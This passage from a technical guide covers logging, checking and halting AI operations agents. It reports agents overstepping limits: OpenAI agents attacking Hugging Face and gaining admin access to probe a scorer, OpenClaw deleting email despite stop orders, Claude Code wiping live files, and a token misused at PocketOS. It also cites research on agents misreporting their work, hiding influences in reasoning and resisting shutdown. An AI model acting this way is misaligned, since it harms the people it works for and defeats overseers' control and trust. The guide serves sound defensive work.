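To find such actions, the team can compare its log with an independent record. Large cloud providers keep audit logs of the requests they receive, such as Amazon's CloudTrail. The comparison works best if the gateway stores the request ID that the provider returns for each change. Matching by time is less reliable, since clocks can differ and two similar changes can happen within a second of each other.

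Suppose the provider's record for one month contains 412 changes made from the agent's account, and 409 of them match entries in the log. The match rate is 99.3%, but the team should still investigate the other three changes. The first is harmless, because the provider had recorded one approved change as two. The second happened as the gateway crashed, before it could store the request number. The third is the deletion of an old backup at 03:12, on a night with no open incident. Nobody can explain it, so the team cancels the agent's credentials and looks for the person or program that used them outside the gateway.

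The team should also check that every change in the log appears in the provider's record. A change missing from that record may never have happened, so the engineers may believe they have fixed something that is still broken.

A search limited to the agent's own account would have missed the deletion at PocketOS, because the token belonged to someone else. So the team should also look for changes made from the machines where the agent runs, whichever account made them. CloudTrail, the provider's record, doesn't include reads and writes of individual stored files unless the customer turns that logging on. It also doesn't include what happens inside a database that the customer runs, so the shop's order database would need its own audit record.

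### What to keep, and for how long

Storage is cheap at the shop's scale. Suppose the agent handles 100 alerts a month and makes 60 tool calls for each, or 6,000 in all. At 2 kilobytes per entry, a month's entries take up 12 megabytes. If the model receives an average of 100,000 tokens before each call, at about 4 bytes per token, the copies of its input take up another 2.4 gigabytes a month. A year of entries and copies comes to about 29 gigabytes, which costs less than $1 a month to store at an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month. A company with thousands of times as many alerts could cut most of the cost by saving only the text added at each step, because each input repeats nearly all of the previous one.

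Teams that sample their traces to save money shouldn't sample the action log. A team that kept a random 10% of agent sessions would have no record of what the agent did in about nine out of ten incidents. Keeping only the important spans is difficult because the software often decides whether to keep a span when the span starts. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available by then for agent spans: the type of operation, the model's provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these shows whether the agent is about to change something. A team that has to save space can drop the bulky results of old reads and keep the log entries.

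A log of everything the agent read will also contain any secrets it came across. The tools should remove passwords, tokens and card numbers before they pass a result to the model or write it to the log. Some will get through anyway, and an append-only log makes them hard to remove. If a customer's card number ends up in entry 2, deleting it breaks the chain.

The shop can avoid this by keeping the contents in separate storage and putting only their hash in the chained entry. It can then delete the contents without breaking the chain. However, a card number is short enough that someone could try every possible number until one produced the right hash. To prevent this, the tool adds a long random value to the contents before hashing them, and the shop deletes that value along with the contents.

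How long to keep the log depends on how long after an action questions about it may come up. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August 2026 and traced related behaviour by its agents back to 8 May. A company that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost that history before the investigation began. The shop might keep log entries for a year but their contents, which carry more personal data, for only six months. It also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as an investigation starts.

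### What the records settled after the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

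On 19 July, a security monitor alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but the alert did not point to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and one of OpenAI's server names. OpenAI thus traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, by matching its records with those Hugging Face had made independently.

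OpenAI had some of the evidence much earlier. On 27 June, after a different alert, its responders found that agents in the same kind of test were using a software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the messages meant.

OpenAI later gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt access to its records for six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had the transcripts and a copy of the main message board, so they could often trace a message to the agents that had written and read it. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

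The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on a machine the attackers had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning text and messages, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. Many agents were already convinced that their own task was impossible, so a solution would have been little use to them. The recovered actions fit either motive. Reasoning text can also mislead, but here it revealed a possibility that was hard to see from the actions alone.

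The researchers estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each one. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The researchers also don't know why many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July.

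Better record-keeping would have prevented some of the other gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions, so the researchers had to estimate those, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The faked tool calls they found were all small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out that they missed subtler ones. They also can't rule out that agents edited the message board. They never saw an attempt succeed, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. An append-only copy stored elsewhere, made as the messages arrived, would have shown whether agents had changed any of them.

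The records were hard to analyze because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of model time to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large part of the data out of a draft chart. With short, structured log entries, ordinary software could have done some of this work, such as counting the agents that contacted a given server.

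### When the EU AI Act requires logs

The EU AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds and uses its own agent is normally both provider and deployer.

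Most operations agents, including the shop's, fall outside these rules. Those that are covered would most likely fall under the Act's entry on critical infrastructure, which applies to AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Cloud computing services and data centres can count as critical digital infrastructure, so an agent at a large cloud provider is closer to being covered than the shop's.

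To count as high-risk, the agent must also be a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, and gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. So an agent that rolls back software releases for a cloud provider is probably not high-risk, while one that controls the fire alarms in its data centres probably is. An agent that can restart a waterworks' control software is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger people even if nobody bought it as a safety device. A company in that position needs legal advice before it relies on being exempt.

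The Act's list of high-risk systems also covers uses unrelated to infrastructure, including systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the shop had its agent score how well each on-call engineer handled incidents, it could fall under the same logging duties as the waterworks.

The duties for the uses on this list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

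## Checking the agent's account of what it found and did

During an outage, an engineer will read the agent's brief, and later perhaps its message that the repair is finished, but she won't read through the action log. The brief and the message are the agent's account of its own work, so she needs a quick way to check them.

"Transparency" can mean at least three things: evidence that a reader can check, the reasons the agent gives for its conclusion, and disclosure of what the agent is and may do. Checkable evidence is the most useful during an incident. If the agent attributes the incident to the 14:00 release and cites a climb in database connections, the engineer can check the graph in ten seconds without having to trust the model. The agent's stated reasons may sound convincing even if something else led it to its answer. Disclosure lets the engineer know whether the agent might be changing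 the system while she works, but it doesn't help her judge a diagnosis. A fixed line at the top of every brief can provide this disclosure, such as "Triage agent, version 3, read-only".

Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat transparency as one of three safety requirements at Google. They want each agent to log the signals it used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its level of confidence. Only the signals are evidence that someone else can check directly, since the rest is the agent's own account.

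### A brief that can be proved wrong

Suppose product search on the shop's website becomes slow one Monday morning, and the agent posts this brief:

"Search is slow because this morning's release overloaded the search database. The logs look clean and other services are healthy. Restarting the database should fix it."

The engineer can't tell which release this means, which logs the agent searched, or whether it measured the overload or guessed. A better brief from the same investigation would separate what the agent observed from what it inferred:

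| Part | Text of the brief | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The median search has taken 8 seconds since 09:20, up from 0.3. | 1 |
| Observed | The search database's processors have been 98% busy since 09:19, up from 35%. | 2 |
| Observed | A new version of the recommendations service went live at 09:15. | 3 |
| Inferred | The new version is overloading the database. Only the timing supports this. | 2, 3 |
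| Rejected | A surge of customers: there are 210 searches a minute, which is normal for a Monday. | 4 |
| Rejected | A failing disk: disk reads take as long as they did yesterday. | 5 |
| Missing | Which database queries are slow: the log search timed out after 30 seconds. | 6 |
| Next check | Count the database's queries by sender. If the recommendations service sends the same queries as before 09:15, this diagnosis is wrong. | not yet run |

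Each number links to an entry in the action log, which shows the query's time range and status. The vague brief describes the logs as "clean", but the search of those logs never finished.

The agent has no access to the database's statistics, so the engineer runs the count herself. The recommendations service is sending the same queries as before, but a finance report that started at 09:18 is scanning every product in the shop. She stops the report and search recovers. The agent's diagnosis was wrong, but checking it took her only a minute. With the vague brief, she might have restarted the database or undone a harmless release.

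Listing the observations separately also helps when the agent has found the cause but overlooked it. *How we built an AI SRE agent*, by Shan and Ratchford, describes an early version of Datadog's agent that investigated delays in Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. One of its 12 tool calls found the cause, a jump in the time Kafka took to record readers' progress. Other calls returned alarming errors from another service, and the agent's summary gave the wrong cause. An engineer who saw all the main observations might have spotted the jump.

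In another incident, the early version reported that a program had crashed because it ran out of memory. That was true, but it ran out because unusually large messages had filled the memory. Checking next what was using the memory would have led the engineer to those messages. Shan and Ratchford report that the current version of the agent, which Datadog sells, gets both cases right.

Before anyone reads a brief, ordinary software can confirm that every number in it refers to a real log entry, that the query finished, and that the query covered the right minutes. Software can't determine whether the inference follows from the observations, so the brief also needs a check that could disprove the inference.

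### What reasoning text can be used for

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the reasoning text AI Operator shows engineers, together with stored records of its actions, makes every autonomous decision "fully auditable". The action records support an audit, but the reasoning text is weaker evidence because it may leave out what actually led to the decision.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, so an honest account should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

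Both models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate for hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with people was 53.9%, lower than for most other hints. This matters during an incident because an engineer may write "I bet it's the payment company" in the team's chat. An agent that reads the chat might adopt her guess and present it as its own finding without mentioning her message.

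Young also searched for words that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap suggests that reasoning text can reveal influences that are missing from a brief.

These tests may understate how reliable reasoning text is in a long investigation, because a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out any steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found reasoning text more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task.

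Du and colleagues found that readers also can't easily tell which steps in a model's reasoning mattered. They took mathematical solutions written mostly by small models, restarted the model 50 times from each step, and measured how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible mistake in the problem's setup didn't change that rate, but a similar sentence about a possible mistake in one point's coordinates raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the restarts showed. An engineer who skims an agent's reasoning for the decisive step may have the same trouble.

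An agent's conclusion can also contradict its stated reasons. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had agents play poker in a simulator that could calculate the right move. In about a third of the errors that could be explained, an agent using Anthropic's Haiku model restated a rule, estimated the inputs correctly, and then drew a conclusion that broke the rule. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The action gateway therefore needs to enforce an agent's limits even when the agent states them correctly.

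Reasoning text can also be more useful for checking some models than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports lower monitorability, or how well observers can detect misbehaviour from such text, for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Engineers can still look for leads in the agent's reasoning text. It may show where an investigation went wrong, for example if the agent wrote that it would treat a failed search as one that found nothing. Signs of misbehaviour in the text are a good reason to investigate, as they were after the Hugging Face break-in. But their absence is only weak evidence that the agent behaved well, and the text can't prove that a check took place.

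To find out whether a piece of information influenced the agent, a team can replay the incident with and without that information. Suppose the shop runs the agent 20 times with the engineer's guess in the chat and 20 times without it. If the agent blames the payment company in 12 of the first 20 runs but only 2 of the others, the guess is influencing it, even if the agent never mentions the chat in its reasoning text.

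### When the agent reports work it didn't do

Agents also make false claims about their own actions. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which write a report after finishing a task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real projects with the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

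In one of their cases, an agent sent out a fix to a live system and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but later checks found that it came from the old version, which was still running, and that the new build hadn't started. During an outage, a report like that could lead engineers to end the response while customers were still affected.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In others, it had misdescribed an observation, credited work to the wrong version or component, or presented a possible cause as established. Many of these claims appeared alongside real edits and passing tests, so such evidence of work doesn't show that an agent's report is accurate.

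Comparing the agent's account with the action log can catch such claims. Suppose the rollback that began at 14:22 had reached only nine of the shop's 12 machines, but the agent had posted "Restored version 51 on all machines. Checkout is healthy and no orders were lost. I made no changes to the order database."

| Claim | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Restored version 51 on all machines | The gateway finished the change on 9 of 12 machines. | false |
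| Checkout is healthy | The last health check ran at 14:21, before the change. | unsupported |
| No orders were lost | The agent ran no query about orders. | unsupported |
| Made no changes to the order database | Neither the gateway nor the database recorded a change by the agent. | supported |

Times and versions matter in the health check example because a program that only looked for a successful health check would find one and accept the claim.

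A log can accurately record a tool's response even when that response is wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers interfered with websites while agents used them. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared success in at least 99% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. After the shop's rollback, the agent should therefore check which version each machine is running and whether checkouts are succeeding.

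Agents can also exaggerate how much they examined. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line of a file counted as reading it. The final report was misleading in 80% of those runs. It claimed a full review in about 53% of them and didn't mention the unread files in another 27%.

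Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to use sub-agents increased the number of complete reviews, but the incomplete ones were still misleading in at least 83% of runs for every model tested. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates may not apply to incident work.

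Software can also test the agent's claim that it checked every service. If the shop has nine services and the log contains completed searches for only six, the software can add the other three to the brief's list of missing data.

Some omissions are reasonable, because nobody wants a brief that lists 60 tool calls. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that coding agents' final messages mentioned about one action in eleven. As an agent's work departed from its original plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work. An engineer should therefore check the report more carefully if the agent changed course. The shop's gateway could add a list of every production change to the agent's message, so that the list doesn't depend on what the model includes.

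A second model can help check claims written in ordinary language, but it needs testing too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts on 99 claims with a person's. The person judged 63 of the claims unsupported, and the model accepted 37 of those, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

Yang and colleagues had better results with a checker that ran on GPT-6 Astra and looked for the kinds of false claim they had catalogued. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The better checker still missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, so a team should use ordinary code to check versions, times and counts.

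### What a stated confidence of 90% is worth

Some agents attach a confidence to each diagnosis. An agent is well calibrated if its diagnoses are right as often as it predicts, so about nine in ten of those it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose the shop collects 50 diagnoses that its agent gave with 90% confidence, and 31 of them (62%) were correct. If the stated confidence were accurate, about 45 would have been correct, and a result as low as 31 would almost never happen by chance. With only 50 diagnoses, the agent's true accuracy at this confidence level could still be anywhere from about 49% to 75%.

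The difference can change what an engineer should do. Suppose acting on the diagnosis at once shortens the outage by 30 minutes if the diagnosis is right and lengthens it by 60 minutes if it is wrong. If the diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right, acting at once shortens the outage by an average of 21 minutes (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60). At 62%, it lengthens the outage by an average of about 4 minutes (0.62 × 30 − 0.38 × 60 = −4.2), so the engineer should check the diagnosis first.

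An overconfident agent can still be useful if its higher figures go with better diagnoses. Here are the results for two agents with the same record at 90%:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Agent A correct | Agent B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 31 (62%) | 31 (62%) |
| 70% | 30 | 12 (40%) | 18 (60%) |
| 50% | 20 | 4 (20%) | 12 (60%) |

Agent A is overconfident at every level, but its diagnoses are clearly right more often when it states 90% confidence than when it states 50%. The shop could replace the agent's stated confidence with the measured accuracy and write "diagnoses at this level have been right 62% of the time". Agent B is right about equally often whatever confidence it states, so the shop should leave that figure out of its briefs.

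The team can collect these figures from its replay tests and reviewed incidents, as long as it records the agent's confidence before anyone knows the cause. Resolve AI sells such agents, and its guide *Building agents for on-call and incidents?* recommends testing calibration along with cases where the agent should admit it doesn't know. Google's white paper requires agents to log their confidence but doesn't report how often confident agents are right.

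### Whether engineers catch the mistakes

A brief that can be checked helps only if someone checks it. In slides for a 2026 USENIX conference on reliability engineering, Budichenko claims that human approval doesn't work because people rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the same in code review if engineers have to read four to ten times as much code. Both are warnings from practitioners rather than experimental results.

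Experiments give this concern some support. In three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, summarised by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, people found plain lists of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Links in an incident brief could have the same effect if an engineer treats them as proof without opening them.

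Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also describe a small study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work. In interviews, 17 developers described relying on spot checks instead of full reviews. In another study, which compared ways of supervising agents that operate computers, the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. This is a reason to have the gateway block dangerous actions before an engineer has to judge them.

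None of these studies gave on-call engineers a wrong diagnosis during an outage, when they have less time to check but also know their systems well. A company can test how its own engineers respond to one by running drills on recorded incidents. Ten engineers could each handle four incidents, two with a correct brief and two with a plausible but wrong one. The company would tell them beforehand that some briefs are wrong, though this may make them more careful than usual. It would record whether they opened the links, how long they followed the wrong diagnosis and what made them drop it.

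Half of the wrong briefs could list rejected explanations and a next check, while the other half give only the diagnosis and its links. With ten drills of each kind, the team could detect only a very large difference between the two formats. But if engineers acted on the wrong diagnosis in 15 of the 20 drills, the team would know that the engineers' approval offers little protection.

Live records can reveal the same problem. Suppose the agent proposes 100 mitigations, and later reviews find that 20 were wrong. The engineers rejected only three of those 20, along with one correct proposal. Their 96% approval rate therefore doesn't show that the agent is good, because they missed most of its mistakes.

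## Stopping the agent quickly

Engineers sometimes approve wrong proposals, so an agent will sometimes start a harmful change that someone has to stop. Stopping the agent doesn't repair what it has already changed, so the benefit depends mostly on how quickly it stops.

### An agent that ignored orders to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, and it did so on a small test inbox. On her real inbox it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, and it continued after she told it to stop. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

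The real inbox was much larger than the test one, and it filled the model's context window. When this happens, programs that run agents often use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that during compaction the agent lost her instruction to ask first. That doesn't explain why her later orders failed too. Many agents read new messages only between steps, so the orders may have been waiting in a queue. Alternatively, the model may have read them and carried on.

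In controlled tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. A team may not know in advance whether its agent will lose an instruction, miss a message or resist shutdown, so it needs a way to stop the agent that works in all three cases.

### Five ways to halt an agent

The methods below run from weakest to strongest.

| Method | When it takes effect | What it depends on | What may keep running |
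|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop | when the model next reads its messages | the model obeying | everything |
| End its loop | within seconds of reaching the machine | access to the machine that runs the loop | commands it has started, sub-agents on other machines |
| Refuse its calls at the gateway | at its next request | a working gateway that the agent can't bypass | changes the gateway has already passed on, the agent's reads |
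| Revoke its credentials | from seconds to hours, depending on the system | a complete list of its credentials | jobs that other systems have accepted, commands on its own machine |
| Cut its network or shut down its machine | usually within seconds | outside control of the network or machine | jobs that other systems have accepted; after a network cut, local commands too |

Telling the agent to stop is still worth trying, because it takes one message and may let the agent finish a step tidily. But the engineer should start a stronger method at the same time, in case the message doesn't work.

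Ending the loop worked for Yue once she reached the computer. This prevents the model from choosing another step, but a command that the agent has already started can keep running as a separate process. *Claude deleted my one week work!*, an unverified post by Saw_Moe on a Google developer forum, quotes an agent's statement that one of its delete commands had been running for more than 16 minutes. The engineer also has to pause the program that starts agent sessions, because it may start a new one a minute later if the alert is still open and nobody is working on it.

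Refusing calls at the action gateway leaves the agent running but unable to change anything through the approved route. Refusals during a halt should be final, which requires a separate rule from the one for ordinary rejections. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design for repairing services made of many small programs, in which a checker outside the agent validates each repair, tells the agent which limit a rejected repair broke and lets it try again, up to three times in all. This feedback helps when the agent has made an ordinary mistake, but during a halt it would encourage the agent to look for a request that the gateway still accepts.

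Revoking credentials also stops requests that go around the gateway, provided the team knows which credentials the agent has. The agent at PocketOS had found a token made for another purpose, so cancelling its own account would not have stopped it. How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how each system checks credentials. Some systems check with the issuer at every request, so they reject a revoked credential immediately. Others accept a signed token until it expires, so an agent with a one-hour token might be able to use it for most of an hour after the team cancels its account. The team should measure this delay for each system the agent can reach.

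Shutting down the machine ends the agent's loop and every local command, but it doesn't stop a job that another system has already accepted, such as a rollback that the release system is carrying out. It also ends the agent's investigation and can destroy evidence held only in the machine's memory. The shop's engineer would do better to block the agent's changes at the gateway first, so that it can still read data, and use the stronger methods if the cloud provider's records show that changes are continuing.

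### How much damage an agent can do before the halt

The number of changes an agent makes after it goes wrong can't exceed

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + f

Here r is the highest rate at which the agent makes changes, t₁ is the time to detect the problem, t₂ is the time to decide on a halt, t₃ is the time for the halt to take effect, and f is the number of changes already under way that will finish despite the halt.

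A case from September 2026 shows how much damage an agent can do in under two minutes. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the working files. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the working files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes how the agent wrote its own cleanup script. The script protected top-level junctions but followed those nested deeper into the live project. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 live ones, and destroyed the stored history from which the developer could have recovered them. The account rests on the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

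The script deleted about 540 files a second. Suppose the developer had noticed the problem after 20 seconds, taken 30 to decide, and needed 10 to end the script. That is fast for a person, but the script could still have deleted about 32,000 files in those 60 seconds. Keeping the loss below 100 files would have required stopping the script in less than a fifth of a second. Three of the methods in the table would not have worked, because the script ran on the same computer as the files and did not need a gateway, a credential or a network.

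Detection can take far longer than the other two steps. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after the attack ended, so a faster stop button would have made no difference.

A rate cap, a limit on how many changes an agent may make in a given time, is often easier to improve than people's reaction times. Here is its effect on the file deletions, ignoring those in flight:

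| Limit on deletions | Halt after 10 seconds | Halt after 60 seconds | Halt after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5,400 | 32,000 | 55,550, because the script has finished |
| 10 a second | 100 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 10 in any minute | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A limit of ten changes in any minute has to apply to every 60-second period. If the counter resets at the start of each clock minute, an agent can make ten changes at 14:20:59 and ten more at 14:21:00.

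To be useful, the cap also has to sit in the system that makes the changes and count the files, machines or share of capacity affected. The agent in the file case started one script, so a limit on tool calls would have counted one action. A stricter cap slows repairs as well as mistakes, so the strictest isn't always the best. The shop's rollback covered 12 machines in five minutes. At one machine a minute it would have taken 12 minutes, and up to 280 more checkouts would have failed in the extra seven. The shop could allow a faster rate for rollbacks its engineers have rehearsed than for other changes.

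A rate cap cannot prevent damage caused by the first change. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the production database, so even a limit of one change a day would not have prevented this. Irreversible actions therefore need a person's approval. At the shop, these would include deleting stored data, emailing customers and paying refunds. Since engineers can also approve mistakes, making actions reversible where possible is safer still, for example by moving files to a backup area and deleting them a week later.

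### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts the agent when it passes a limit. It removes the time a person takes to decide and usually shortens detection. With a breaker that tripped at 100 deletions and took one second to stop it, the agent would have deleted about 640 files instead of 55,550.

That limit is hard to choose because about 7,300 of the deletions were intended, according to TechRadar. A breaker set at 100 would have interrupted the job even if the script had been correct. One set at 8,000 would have allowed the intended job but might have let through about 8,500 deletions, many of them of live files. It would have been better to halt the job at the first deletion outside the test copy. The breaker would then have had to check where each junction led, because the script mistakenly treated the live folders as part of the copy.

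The shop might give its agent these breakers:

| Trigger | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| a third restart of the same service within an hour | repeating a fix that works for only a few minutes |
| checkout failures rise by 10 percentage points within two minutes of a change | a repair that makes the outage worse |
| five refused requests in one session | searching for a way past the gateway |
| a change in the provider's records with no matching log entry | using a route around the gateway |

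Without the first breaker, an agent could restart the checkout service all night. A tripped breaker should stay tripped until a person resets it. If it reset itself after an hour, the agent could start the same cycle again.

Breakers can also trip when the agent isn't causing the problem. Checkout failures may rise after a change because the original fault is spreading, and halting the agent would then interrupt a useful repair. The team can estimate how often this happens by running the breaker rules on records of past incidents.

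### Google's emergency controls

Google's white paper requires rate limits for agents, as well as automatic circuit breakers to prevent runaway loops. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require every action by an agent to be "highly interruptible". Actions have to be designed to allow this. An engineer can't interrupt a tool that moves all of a cell's traffic in one step, but if it moves 10% at a time, she has nine chances to stop it.

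For emergencies, Google's gateway has a set of controls called the "Red Button". They let engineers do three things, which affect different parts of the damage bound:

| Control | Effect | What the agents can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause all actions in flight | stops changes that have started but not finished | investigate, and request new actions unless someone blocks them |
| Block new actions | refuses every further change | investigate, and finish changes already under way unless someone pauses them |
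| Withdraw L3 everywhere | every action needs a person's approval | investigate, propose changes, and carry out approved ones |

An engineer who wants all changes to stop needs both of the first two. Withdrawing L3 is milder, and it suits a large outage where agents may still propose useful changes but their usual assumptions about spare capacity no longer hold. It also creates a lot of review work. If 20 agents each propose a change every five minutes, engineers will have 240 proposals an hour to review. At two minutes each, that would occupy eight engineers full-time during the outage, and any who fell behind would be tempted to approve proposals without reading them.

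Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the controls pause actions "instantly", but they give no measured times and describe no case of anyone using them. The controls are part of the same gateway that carries out the changes, so engineers need another way to stop the agent if the gateway is faulty or unreachable.

### What a halt leaves half finished

Suppose the shop's engineer halts the agent at 14:24, two minutes into the rollback. Five of the 12 machines now run the old version of the checkout service, a sixth has stopped and not yet restarted, and six still run the faulty version. Those six keep using up database connections that all the machines share, so customers may see no improvement. If she needs ten minutes to work out what state the system is in, up to 400 more checkouts fail.

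Stopping an agent midway through a repair can leave the service worse off than before. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent repairs a service by shutting down all its copies, correcting the settings and starting three copies again. The paper scores the severity of the failure as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. The score rises from 15 before the repair to 22 during it, then falls to 11 afterwards. An engineer who saw the rise to 22 and halted the agent would leave the service with no running copies.

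The halt should therefore normally take effect at the next safe stopping point, which the team has to define in advance for each action. In the shop's rollback, the safe points lie between machines, so the agent would finish the sixth machine and not start the seventh. An immediate stop should remain available for actions that do harm at every step, such as deleting files.

After the halt, the engineer can finish the change, undo it or leave it as it is. She should probably finish the rollback if she halted the agent for an unrelated reason. If she halted the agent because the old version was corrupting orders, she should undo the rollback.

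### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

STRATUS, from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, is a system of agents that repairs cloud services without a person's approval. It refuses any command it can't undo or converts it into one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Each repair works as follows:

1. The system gives one agent the sole right to make changes, so that two agents can't interfere with each other.
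2. It records the state of the service and its severity score.
3. The agent carries out its plan, which may contain at most 20 commands.
4. The system scores the service again. If the score is the same or lower, the changes stay.
5. If the score is higher or the service has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

The order in step 5 matters when one command depends on another. If the agent created a new settings file and then pointed the service to it, deleting the file first would leave the service pointing to a file that no longer exists.

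Chen and colleagues prove that after a repair is completed or undone, the severity score is no higher than when the failure began. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They concede that this is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system. A sent email, for example, can't be recalled by a rollback. The guarantee also doesn't cover the time during the repair. In another of their examples, a bad repair raises the score from 15 to 30, and customers are exposed to the more severe failure until the undo brings the score back down. The score can also miss harm, since a repair that silently corrupts orders sets off no alert and would count as a success.

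Undo made a large difference in tests. STRATUS ran with GPT-4o, now an old model, on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, each undone if it failed | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying alone hardly helped, apparently because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. An engineer who takes over from a halted agent may have the same problem if nobody has undone the agent's earlier attempts.

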